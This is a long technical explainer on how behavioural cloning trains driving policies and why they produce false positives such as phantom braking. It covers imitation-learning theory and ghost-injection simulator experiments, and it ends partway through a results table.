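# Behavioural Cloning and False Positives in Learned Driving Policies

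## How a car learns to drive by imitation, and what counts as a false positive

Behavioural cloning trains a computer to drive by having it copy recorded driving. It yields a driving policy, the function that turns what a car senses into a planned path or commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Policies trained this way sometimes brake, swerve or stay put when no hazard or traffic rule requires it, as do cars with older, hand-programmed software. Drivers call unneeded sudden braking "phantom braking".

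One such case occurred on the morning of 21 February 2022. The owner of a 2021 Tesla Model 3 was on the 405 freeway with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, engaged. The Tesla braked although the road was clear and the nearest car ahead was over 100 yards away, and the driver behind swerved to avoid hitting it. The owner complained the next day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11453469* (2022), a copy of the agency's record, reproduces the complaint.

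The complaint illustrates how needless braking looks from outside the software, but nobody has verified it, and even if it is accurate, it does not establish what went wrong. The car's perception software may have reported an object that was not there, the car may have slowed for some other bad reason despite correct perception, or a separate emergency braking system may have intervened. These faults have different causes and remedies. An end-to-end learned policy was probably not driving, since Tesla kept hand-written driving rules on highways until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

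### Copying a driver

Cloning starts with a recording of an expert, the driver whom the policy is to copy. For *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) at Wayve, a London company, recorded about 30 hours of human driving over six months in a European city. Three cameras took 15 frames a second while the car logged its speed and steering. Each recorded moment pairs an observation $o$ (the images) with an action $a$ (what the driver did). The team added a route command $c$ afterwards, such as "turn left", because the images alone don't show which way the driver meant to go at a junction.

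Next comes a loss $\ell$, a number that measures how far the network's proposed action lies from the expert's. Hawke and colleagues squared the differences in speed and steering over a short stretch of the future. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, took the absolute difference, which tracks actual driving performance better. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until the total loss over all $N$ recorded moments is as small as possible:

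$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy. Training it this way is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs. Most driving is nearly straight and in the middle of a lane, so those moments dominate the sum. To compensate, Hawke and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer steering angles and speeds.

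In the last step, the policy drives the car. The Wayve team tested its policy on two routes of about a kilometre each, in the same city as the training routes but absent from the training data, and counted how often the safety driver had to intervene. When the policy drives, its own actions determine what the cameras record next, so a small mistake can take the car somewhere the expert never went, and errors can then grow over the drive.

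The expert can be a program instead of a person. Codevilla and colleagues had a program drive in a simulator for more than 400 hours, of which they kept 100 and trained on 10 by default. The program was a privileged expert, meaning that it got the exact state of the scene directly from the simulator. The network that copied it had only one camera image, the car's speed and the route command. False positives can arise because the network has to act on these inputs instead of the exact state.

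### A list of objects or a camera image

How false positives enter depends on what the policy receives. In the traditional design, perception software turns the sensor data into a list of objects with positions, sizes and usually a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the planner works from that list. Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) cloned a planner of this type in *Driving Through Ghosts*. They point out that its training data can pair the same input with opposite actions. If perception reports a nonexistent car in the lane, the expert, who knows it isn't there, drives straight through the spot, and the recording pairs "car ahead" with "keep going". In another recording, the car is real and the expert stops.

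An end-to-end network produces no such list. It takes in images and outputs a path or a set of controls, and training adjusts everything in between together. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* that this design is attractive because hand-offs between separate modules lose information and accumulate errors. The drawback is that engineers can no longer inspect what one module passes to the next.

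Many current systems fall between these two designs. Holtz and colleagues' own network converts six camera views into a top-down grid of learned features, which the planner uses. An object detector also uses the grid, but only to help shape the features, and the planner never receives the detector's list of objects. If the detector reports a car that is not there, the grid may well be wrong, but the report itself cannot make the vehicle brake. In a network with no detector, the idea of a false detection is hard to apply, because there is no report to check and an observer can see only the braking.

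### Three errors that look alike

A false detection, which engineers also call a ghost, is an object that the perception system reports but that does not exist. A false positive response occurs when the car brakes, stops, swerves or fails to set off although no real hazard or rule requires it. A false alarm is an unnecessary warning or intervention by a separate monitor or emergency brake. Any of these can happen without the others.

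Bühler and colleagues give an example of a false detection that doesn't affect the driving. The perception system in their simulated car detects an object in the road that isn't there, but the policy drives on, and moments later it stops for a real object. An evaluation of the detector would count the false detection as an error, even though a passenger would not have noticed it.

A policy can stop the car needlessly even when it perceives the road correctly. The standard example is what Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. In recorded driving, a car that is standing still (at a red light, say) nearly always remains still in the next instant. A policy that receives the car's speed as an input can learn to associate low speed with no throttle, and the car then stops too much and has trouble restarting. Hawke and colleagues describe the same failure.

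False alarms can also occur without a driving policy. The unverified complaint in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11669845* (2025) describes a woman driving a day-old Tesla Model Y to work in June 2025 when it braked hard from around 40 mph to a complete stop. The driver behind nearly hit her. She was reportedly using neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious driver-assistance system, so the car's automatic emergency braking was probably the cause. It may have reacted to something that wasn't there, or to a real object that the car was not going to hit. For example, a parked car on a bend can look like an imminent collision to software that assumes the car will continue straight, even though the driver is about to steer round it.

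Cases where both systems are on are harder to sort. According to vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11705810* (2025), another Model Y owner had Full Self-Driving engaged on a residential street at night in December 2025 when automatic emergency braking came on with nothing visible ahead. If the owner named the right system, the learned policy did not cause the braking. But owners and the press do not always name the right system. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022) attributed phantom braking to the cars' collision-warning and emergency-braking systems. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed that investigation, treats the alleged defect as "separate and distinct" from emergency braking, and notes that an emergency intervention comes with audible and visual warnings. The Model 3 owner on the 405 blamed the "auto-braking safety feature"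 but reported no warning, which is weak evidence that the driver-assistance system was responsible.

The regulator, NHTSA, also distinguishes between detecting and responding. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla about possible traffic violations under Full Self-Driving, NHTSA asks whether the system can "accurately detect" signals, signs and lane markings and whether it can "appropriately respond" to them.

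### Why detectors report things that are not there

Recall is the share of real objects that a detector detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. Designers trade one against the other by choosing a cut-off, the confidence score below which the software discards a detection. In an invented example with 100 real objects, a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 reports 90 of them along with 5 false positives, so its recall is 90% and its precision is about 95%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 makes it report 99 of them along with 40 false positives, which raises recall to 99% but reduces precision to about 71%.

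For safety, designers tend to choose the lower cut-off. If the detector misses a pedestrian, a planner that works only from the object list cannot recover the missing detection, whereas a false positive comes with a position and, usually, a low score that later stages can use. Bühler and colleagues therefore assume a perception system tuned for high recall, and regard false positives as the main failure of such systems.

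Even very small false positive rates matter on the road. At 15 frames a second, a false detection in one frame out of 10,000 would occur about every eleven minutes. Most of these would do no harm, since software can require an object to persist over several frames before the car reacts. But there is still a trade-off, because waiting for more frames also delays the reaction to a real pedestrian.

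### Unneeded by what standard

A detection is a ghost if the object does not exist. It is less clear whether an action was needed, and researchers have judged this by at least three standards.

In a simulator, the true state of the world is available. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) counts the start of a hard brake as unnecessary if the simulator's exact record of the scene shows no need for hard braking at that moment. This is about as precise as a definition gets, but it still depends on a rule for when a given distance and speed require hard braking, and a more cautious rule would count less of the braking as unnecessary.

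On public roads, usually only human judgement is available to identify a false positive. The complaints behind NHTSA's investigation rely on drivers' reports that they saw no vehicle ahead in their lane that could have triggered the slowing. Drivers overlook things, and may overlook more when they stop paying close attention because the car is steering. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, automates part of the judging with another AI model, the Critic, which flags poor driving in Waymo's logs. This makes it practical to judge millions of miles of driving, but it doesn't make the judgements more objective.

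Another way to identify a false positive is to ask what would have happened if the car had not braked. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a version of this, in which the company takes an event that the Critic has flagged, generates alternative behaviour for the car, and simulates it. If the car could have kept its speed without anyone coming to harm, it did not need to brake. The accuracy of this test is limited by how realistically the simulation models everyone else on the road.

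These standards can conflict. If a car slows for a child standing at the kerb and she stays where she is, the braking was unnecessary in hindsight, and a simulation without it would end just as well. Most passengers would still want the car to slow. Counting such cases as false positives favours policies that brake less readily, so a count of "unnecessary" braking means little unless the reader knows which standard the study used.

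### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the policy's output with recorded driving without letting the policy control the car. It is easy to run and works with any large set of driving logs. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, so its actions affect what it meets next. Waymo uses the terms slightly differently, for kinds of simulation. In its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), open-loop simulation means replaying a log in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. Open-loop testing has much the same weakness in both senses. If the car brakes for no reason, the replayed vehicle behind it continues as it did in the recording, so the test cannot show whether a real driver would have stopped in time.

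Most closed-loop research takes place in CARLA, an open-source simulator with towns, weather, other cars and pedestrians. It can supply the exact state of the scene, which makes privileged experts possible and lets researchers inject ghosts. Its main measure is the driving score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

Holtz and colleagues give an example of how much the results of the two tests can differ. They trained versions of their network that differed in how much spatial detail reached the planner, and tested them on 220 short CARLA routes. With the full grid of 10,000 cells, the planned path lay on average 1.45 metres from the expert's. With the grid trimmed at the sides and compressed to 375 cells, the average was 1.43 metres, but the share of routes driven successfully rose from 36.36% to 57.43%, and the driving score from 66.86 to 82.62. A version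 with only the trimming had a larger path error than the full grid, 1.53 metres, yet drove better, with 41.97% success. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the full grid lets the planner rely on irrelevant landmarks, and that averaging hides the few moments when this causes serious mistakes. A needless hard brake is one such moment, since it lasts only a second or two in a long log and barely changes the average.

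### Learned policies on the road today

Learned policies now drive both taxis and private cars, but at least at Waymo, they are no longer trained only by cloning human drivers. A generative model in each Waymo car proposes paths, and a separate validation layer checks each one against physical limits and traffic law. That layer is a monitor in the sense used above, and could raise false alarms of its own. Waymo writes that it once "relied heavily on high-quality manual driving data" and that it now has far more driverless mileage than manual driving data. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the policy earns rewards and penalties for its actions in simulation, over what Waymo (2026) says are billions of miles.

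This process still uses imitation, but with a different expert. When the Critic flags poor driving, the improved alternative becomes training data. The "teacher" models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo distils them into smaller "student" models, which generally means training one network to reproduce the output of another. Waymo gives no proportions, so it is unclear how much of the final behaviour still derives from human drivers.

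Tesla went further towards a single network. Fortune dates its switch to an end-to-end design to 2024, first in cities and then on highways, but the design does not show how much of the training is cloning. Electrek reports that version 14 of Full Self-Driving brought "brake stabbing" and new hallucinations. If so, replacing the hand-written rules did not end needless braking. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo argues that its competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems adds risk, because even the best models hallucinate and a car cannot simply reload. Waymo's own paths also come from a learned model, but the company says its system differs by keeping explicit objects alongside the learned features and independently checking the model's output.

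## Theory: what the imitation objective leaves out

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to match the expert's actions as closely as possible, on average, over the expert's own drives. A policy can score well on that average and still brake needlessly. The average leaves out situations the car reaches only through the policy's own mistakes. It also doesn't reflect how serious each kind of mistake is, and it counts the expert's action as correct even when the expert and the policy had different information.

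### How one mistake leads to more

Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Take a drive of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and suppose that in the situations the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

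$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, $\pi$ the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert.

The bound contains $T^2$ because it multiplies the chance of a mistake by the number of steps a mistake can affect. Over $T$ steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, where a low training error guarantees nothing, so all the remaining steps could go wrong too. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$ (a little over a minute at 15 steps a second), the chance of a mistake is at most 0.1 and it can add at most 1,000 to the cost, so the bound on the extra cost is 100. If each mistake affected only its own step, the bound would be $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1.

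Some problems come fairly close to this worst case. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction depends on the one before, so an error carries over until another error cancels it. His formula gives about 47 expected mistakes for the values above.

One mistaken braking action can lead to more braking in the same way. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem similar to the inertia problem, except that the policy relies on its own previous action instead of the car's speed. If it brakes by mistake at a yellow light, that action becomes part of its next input, and it keeps braking. Other researchers class this as causal confusion. Even a policy that doesn't receive its previous action has trouble pulling away after it stops on an open road, because people seldom stop there and the recordings contain few examples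 of pulling away again.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data in the situations that the learner itself produces:

1. The expert drives, and the developers train a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives. In the early rounds, the expert can take the controls at randomly chosen steps, because a weak policy would otherwise spend its time in places that a better one never reaches.
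3. The expert labels each situation that came up with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally keep the policy that does best on validation data.

If a policy has error $\varepsilon$ in the situations it produces, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive, assuming the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, and the bound in the example is 0.1 instead of 100. DAgger's full guarantee adds a term that does not grow with $T$, so 0.1 is only the part that depends on the length of the drive. The comparison assumes the same $\varepsilon$ in both cases, although a policy may well make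 more errors in its own, less familiar situations than in the expert's.

For needless braking, $u$ depends largely on the traffic behind. On an empty road, an expert who took over would pull away and lose a few seconds. With a lorry close behind, one hard brake can cause a crash that the expert cannot undo by taking over. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$, which makes DAgger's bound no better than the one for plain cloning.

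The labelling is also awkward for human experts, who would have to give quick, precise steering and braking commands for a car that does not obey them. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings. A privileged expert in a simulator can provide these labels at every step.

### When plain cloning is enough

The quadratic bound is not the last word on cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied policies that give each possible action a probability and train with the logarithmic loss, which is $\log(1/p)$ if the policy gave the expert's action probability $p$. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

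$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $J$ is a reward instead of a cost, $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $R$ is the maximum total reward for a drive, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the network can represent. If the maximum reward per step is 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, rather than $T^2$ as in the older analysis. For a drive of 1,000 steps, ignoring constants, the same guarantee requires about a thousandth as many recordings.

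The proof measures error over whole drives. Until their first disagreement, the policy and the expert are in the same situations, so the chance that a drive contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who assume a given error per step. Foster and colleagues show how small the error becomes when a network trains on $n$ drives with this loss.

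Driving meets only some of the conditions. The result requires one network with the same parameters at every step, which is how driving policies normally work. But human drivers are not perfectly consistent. Foster and colleagues prove that when an inconsistent expert can earn reward at every step, the number of recordings needed grows with $T^2$ in the worst case, even for interactive methods such as DAgger. The improvement also depends on the logarithmic loss and does not carry over to the squared and absolute losses that the Wayve and Codevilla teams used.

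The most doubtful condition for the study of false positives is realizability, which requires that the network can represent the expert's behaviour. Foster and colleagues tested their theory on several tasks, including a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and in those two the shortfall did not grow with task length. They had given the imitator the same architecture as the expert so that the condition would hold. It fails if the expert knows that an object is a ghost but nothing in the learner's input reveals this, because then no setting of the parameters reproduces the expert's behaviour.

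In that case the dependence on length can return. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, list partial observability and privileged information among the possible causes of such a mismatch. They prove that every method that adds up a loss step by step can then magnify the unavoidable error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $T$. A different estimator avoids this but requires too much computation to be practical.

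Experiments provide some support too. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) cloned experts that had access to the full state of a simulated walking body, while the learner did not. They varied the task length from 50 to 450 steps, and the cloned policies' shortfall depended strongly on length, more so than with DAgger. Foster and colleagues had seen little such dependence in similar tasks with a realizable expert, so Song and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between expert and learner matters more than a shortage of data. The walking results don't show how large the effect would be in cars, but a driving policy that copies a privileged expert has the same kind of mismatch.

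Spencer and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving company Aurora, sort imitation problems by realizability and by the coverage of the recordings. In their "easy" regime, the network can represent the expert, and more data solves the problem. In the "hard" regime, it cannot, and there are situations that the expert never visits, so an error of order $T^2\varepsilon$ is unavoidable without going back to the expert. In the "Goldilocks" regime between them, the network cannot represent the expert, but the policy meets no situation more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, and cloning's extra error is at most the smaller of $uCT\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. With $C = 20$ and $u = 1$, the running example gives 2 instead of 100. With a simulator, they can reduce the error's growth to order $T\varepsilon$ without new input from the expert, for example by giving more weight to the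 recorded situations that the learner visits most.

Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is relatively common in practice. This seems optimistic for a car that has stopped needlessly in a motorway lane, because recordings of good driving contain almost no such moments, so $C$ is huge or infinite. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning nearly matched the expert on most of the standard control benchmarks they tried, and concluded that those benchmarks are too easy to show compounding errors.

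### Steering and braking are not choices from a list

Counting disagreements works when the actions are discrete, such as "brake" and "go". Brake pressure and steering angle are continuous, so a learner will almost never output exactly the expert's value. The probability of a disagreement is then close to 1 at every step, which makes the bounds above useless. Continuous actions require an analysis based on the distance between the learner's action and the expert's.

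*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some tasks the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the expert is smooth and consistent and the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two possible systems that fit the recordings equally well, and any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of them. The result covers every training method that uses only the recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. Other kinds of policy may avoid this error growth, as may training on recordings in which the expert's drives are sufficiently spread out.

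One such escape is action chunking, in which the policy outputs a short sequence of actions and completes it before using new observations. In the setting of *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), an error can grow like $2^T$ over $T$ steps for a policy that uses only the current state. With chunks of $k$ actions that fit the expert well throughout, the growth is at most of order $(k+1)^{T/k}$. Ignoring constants, over 20 steps this is a factor of about a million for single actions and 1,296 for chunks of five. But chunking can prolong a false positive, because if a chunk begins with a mistaken hard brake, the car follows the mistaken plan until the chunk ends.

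These proofs cover worst cases, and a car on an ordinary road may not behave like the systems in them. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments had continuous controls, like those systems, but its errors did not grow with episode length.

### What the loss does with contradictory labels

A bound on total cost does not show which way a policy will err. To see that, it helps to look at how training handles the same observation paired with different actions. This happens in the recordings that Bühler and colleagues describe, where the expert stops for real objects and drives through ghosts.

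Take an invented example. The learner's input shows an object ahead, and exactly this input occurs 100 times in the training data. In 90 cases the object is a ghost and the expert continues at 10 metres per second. In the other 10 it is real and the expert's target speed is zero. A network trained with squared loss looks for the speed $v$ that minimises

$$90\,(v-10)^2 + 10\,v^2$$

and the answer is 9 metres per second, the average of the labels. That squared loss yields the average is a standard result, which Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use in their own analysis. The expert never drove at 9 in this situation. It is a slight needless slowing in front of every ghost and a collision with every real object.

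Bühler and colleagues trained with absolute loss, which replaces the squares with plain distances, giving $90\,|v-10| + 10\,|v|$ in this example. The minimum is at the median, which here is 10 metres per second, so the policy does not slow down for the object. If 60 of the 100 objects were real, the absolute-loss policy would stop for all of them, including the ghosts, while the squared-loss policy would slow to 4 metres per second. When the data contain only these two actions, absolute loss therefore reproduces the more common one, and the policy switches between them at 50%.

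A policy that outputs probabilities can represent the disagreement correctly, as 90% "go" and 10% "stop", but it still needs a rule for choosing an action. Always choosing the more likely action gives the same result as absolute loss, and sampling from the probabilities makes the car start to brake in one frame out of ten.

### When is it worth braking?

None of these rules takes account of the harm that each mistake does. A simple derivation from decision theory, which does not come from the imitation papers, shows what difference that makes. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is real, $C_{FP}$ the cost of an unneeded stop and $C_{FN}$ the cost of failing to stop for a real object. Braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and driving on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$, so braking is better when

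$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a missed obstacle is 100 times as bad as an unneeded stop, a driver should stop whenever the probability of a real obstacle is above 1/101, or about 1%. In the example with 10 real objects in 100, a driver who followed this rule would stop every time, and 90% of the stops would be unneeded. At the threshold itself, about 99% of stops would be unneeded. Some false positives are therefore acceptable in order to avoid collisions. A policy trained with absolute loss, which would brake only once the probability reached 50%, would brake far too seldom by this standard.

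The derivation assumes that the driver can only brake fully or not at all, but real drivers have gentler options, such as easing off. Suppose that easing off unnecessarily is a tenth as bad as stopping unnecessarily, and that easing off halves the expected harm if the object is real. With the same 100-to-1 ratio, easing off becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 0.2%, and a full stop only at about 1.8%. A driver who can ease off therefore needs to brake hard less often.

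When good drivers are unsure about a hazard, they weigh the costs of a mistake, and recordings of their driving include those decisions. A person who slows for a dark shape on the road at night is making this trade-off, and a network can copy it. A privileged expert is never unsure whether an object exists, so its recordings contain no examples of how to act when an object might not be there.

### Rare obstacles and a great deal of empty road

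The probability $p$ depends on more than the quality of the detector. Suppose there is a real obstacle in 1 frame out of 10,000, and that the detector reports 99% of real obstacles and makes a false detection in 0.1% of empty frames. Of 10,000 frames, one contains an obstacle, which gives 0.99 correct detections on average. The other 9,999 give about 10 false ones. The share of detections that are real is

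$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 9.999} \approx 9\%$$

These figures are also invented, but the effect is general. On a busier street with an obstacle in 1 frame out of 1,000, the same detector's precision would be about 50%. On a quiet motorway with an obstacle in 1 frame out of 100,000, it would be about 1%, which is roughly the threshold for braking in the example above. A response that makes sense in town can be excessive on the motorway, even with the same detector.

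False detections in successive frames are rarely independent, since the shadow or reflection that caused an error in one frame is usually still there in the next. This limits the benefit of requiring two detections in a row. With 1 obstacle in 10,000 frames, the requirement raises precision from 9% to about 99% if false detections are independent, but only to about 11% if a false detection has an 80% chance of recurring in the next frame.

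Base rates also affect what a policy learns. The expert might brake in only 9% of the training frames with a detection. If the input has no confidence score or other clue to separate real objects from ghosts, a policy trained with absolute loss learns to ignore detections, while one trained with squared loss learns to slow by 9% at each detection. Giving extra weight to rare actions, as the Wayve team did for steering angles and speeds, keeps a policy from overlooking rare events but can also cause needless braking. If training counted each braking frame ten times, the policy would act as if about half the detections were real, and with squared loss it would slow to half speed each time.

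### When expert and learner have different information

Contradictory labels usually mean that the expert's action depended on something missing from the learner's input. Bühler and colleagues write the task as

$$\pi(o;\theta) \sim a = \pi_e(s)$$

The expert $\pi_e$ acts on the true state $s$, while the learner must produce the same action $a$ from an observation $o$ that may be wrong or incomplete. This mismatch can push the policy in opposite directions.

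The learner's input may contain an object that the expert rightly ignores. A human driver recognises a drifting plastic bag, or steam from a manhole, and drives through it even if the car's perception system reports an obstacle. With enough such examples, the policy learns to discount obstacles, so ghosts in the training data tend to reduce needless braking and increase the risk of hitting something real. The opposite happens when developers train a policy on perfect object lists and then connect it to an imperfect detector. Its training data contained no false detections, so it is liable to brake for ghosts, which the ghost-object experiments were designed to study.

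In other cases, the expert reacts to a hazard that the learner's sensors miss. A driver may notice brake lights through the windows of the car in front, hear a siren, or glimpse a child's feet under a parked van. The recording then shows braking on an apparently clear road. Suppose drivers pass a row of parked vans 1,000 times and slow from 10 metres per second to 2 on 50 of those passes because of someone the cameras did not pick up. If the inputs are otherwise identical, a policy trained with squared loss will drive at 9.6 metres per second on every pass, and one trained with absolute loss will drive at 10. A policy that draws its actions at random from learned probabilities would sometimes brake when there is no hazard. In practice the inputs are never quite identical, and the network may pick out an accidental feature of those 50 passes, such as the low afternoon sun, and brake whenever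 it recurs.

Shao and colleagues put hidden influences of this sort into a general model. The recorded action is

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^{\varepsilon}$$

where $u_t^o$ is information that only the expert has and $u_t^{\varepsilon}$ is a disturbance that neither expert nor learner observes. Without access to $u_t^o$, they argue, the natural target for the learner is the average of the expert's intended actions, given everything observed so far. Cloning can miss even this target. If a sticking brake slows the car more than the driver intends for several seconds, the recent history carries traces of the fault, and a policy that uses this history can learn to reproduce the extra braking as though the driver had meant it. Their method gets round the problem by using older parts of the history, from before the current disturbance began, which works only if disturbances are short-lived.

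A longer history can also help a policy recognise a false positive. Song and colleagues analyse a model in which each observation identifies the true state except with probability $\delta$, when it can be anything. If the world evolves predictably, the history soon reveals the true state, and an ideal imitator's total loss is of order $\delta$ however long the task. For example, a car that was not there a moment ago, and could not have arrived since, is probably a false positive. If the world changes at random, old observations may be worthless. Song and colleagues construct a case in which the learner's behaviour differs from the expert's by at least the order of $\delta T$, up to a maximum of order 1, no matter how much history the learner uses. With $\delta = 0.001$, drives of about 1,000 steps would reach that maximum. They acknowledge that this case is unrealistic, because the state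 is reshuffled completely at every step. Real roads are only partly predictable, since parked cars stay put but a pedestrian can step out from behind one at any moment.

DAgger does not supply the missing information. It collects labels in situations that the learner produced, but the expert still labels a ghost "go" and an identical-looking real object "stop". In Song and colleagues' experiments with random disturbances to a simulated walking body, more frames did not improve DAgger but sometimes helped reinforcement learning, which did better at the higher noise levels.

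Changing the expert did help. Song and colleagues trained experts under various amounts of random disturbance, then had a learner copy each of them in an environment with a fixed, moderate amount. The best expert to copy had trained with more disturbance than the environment contained. They explain that such an expert acts more smoothly, doing similar things in similar states, so it matters less if the learner cannot tell two states apart. The driving equivalent might be an expert that slows early near any doubtful object, instead of holding its speed for ghost objects and braking hard for real ones.

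### Why the theory gives no rate per mile

The bounds on compounding error do not predict how often a car will brake unnecessarily. An hour of driving at 15 steps a second has 54,000 steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the quadratic bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is 291,600, although the total cost cannot exceed 54,000. This bound is too loose to be informative after 10,000 steps, or about eleven minutes. The linear term $T\varepsilon$ gives 5.4 disagreements an hour, but it includes any departure from the expert, such as braking too late, and does not show how many are unneeded stops.

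The calculations about thresholds and base rates concern braking, but they need measurements that can't be derived from the imitation objective: how common real obstacles are on a given type of road, how often the detector errs, how long its errors last, and how the policy responds to them.

Measuring rare events directly takes many miles. If needless hard brakes occur independently and at a constant rate, and a car covers 30,000 miles without one, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 10,000 miles.

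## Experiments that feed false detections to a learned planner

Only an experiment can show how a cloned policy responds to an object that isn't there. Bühler and colleagues added such objects to a policy's input while it drove in the CARLA simulator. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) used recordings of real traffic to search for detector errors that would make a planner plan a collision. The simulator study measures needless slowing better, but the errors in *EMPERROR* are closer to those of real detectors.

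### An overhead map of confidence scores

Bühler and colleagues' policy takes in a stack of overhead grids of the car's surroundings rather than camera images. Each grid covers one category, such as lane markings or vehicles. In an ordinary grid, a cell holds 1 if an object covers it and 0 if not. In their Soft BEV (for "bird's-eye view") grids, the cell holds the detector's confidence score, such as 0.2 for a doubtful detection. A convolutional network takes the grids, the car's current speed and a route command, and outputs points along the path ahead. A conventional controller then drives the car along them.

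Scores can help a policy learn when to stop if the expert responded differently to objects that otherwise look the same. Take the earlier example of 100 identical-looking objects ahead, of which 90 are ghosts and 10 are real. Without scores, a policy trained with absolute loss drives on every time and hits all 10 real objects. Suppose that 85 ghosts and 1 real object score below 0.5, while 5 ghosts and 9 real objects score above it. The expert then drove on for 85 of the 86 low-scoring objects and stopped for 9 of the 14 high-scoring ones. A policy trained with absolute loss, which Bühler and colleagues used, can therefore learn to drive on when the score is low and stop when it is high. It brakes needlessly for 5 ghosts and hits 1 real object instead of 10.

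The network learns this cut-off from the recordings, so no engineer has to choose it, and it can in principle vary with distance and speed. But it reflects how often the expert stopped, not how bad each kind of mistake is. In the low-scoring group, 1 object in 86 is real. If a collision is 100 times as bad as an unneeded stop, that is enough to justify stopping.

### Ghosts in a simulated town

The privileged expert, CARLA's rule-based autopilot, drove around one simulated town to produce 175,000 frames for training and 34,000 for validation. Bühler and colleagues imitated a detector by giving every real object a random score from a distribution skewed towards high values. With a probability of 10%, they also added a ghost near the car, with a score from a distribution skewed towards low values. They added the ghosts after the drives were recorded, so the expert never reacted to them.

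For comparison, they trained the same network on ordinary grids with exact objects and no false detections. This second policy is called the "plain" policy below.

Both policies then drove in a different town with moderate traffic, on routes from the NoCrash benchmark, where a run fails if the car hits something or doesn't arrive in time. A new ghost appeared with a probability of 10% per frame and survived into later frames at a decay rate of 0.8, with a new score in each frame. Bühler and colleagues write that ghosts typically lasted two to three frames. A constant 80% chance of survival would give an average of five frames, so the chance presumably shrinks as the ghost ages (80%, then 64%, and so on), which gives an average of 2.7. If so, about a quarter of the test frames contained a ghost, which is a harsh rate, although ghosts this brief are a mild test.

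### How much speed the policy recovers

| Policy and test | Average speed (m/s) | Average acceleration | Average jerk | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no ghosts | 4.2 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 0% |
| Plain, ghosts, scores ignored | 3.2 | 2.8 | 24.1 | 0% |
| Plain, ghosts, low scores discarded | 4.0 | 2.5 | 20.6 | 5% |
| Plain, low scores discarded, score distributions shifted | 3.9 | 2.5 | 21.0 | 5% |
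| Soft BEV, ghosts | 4.2 | 2.5 | 20.4 | 5% |
| Soft BEV, ghosts, score distributions shifted | 4.2 | 2.5 | 20.3 | 5% |

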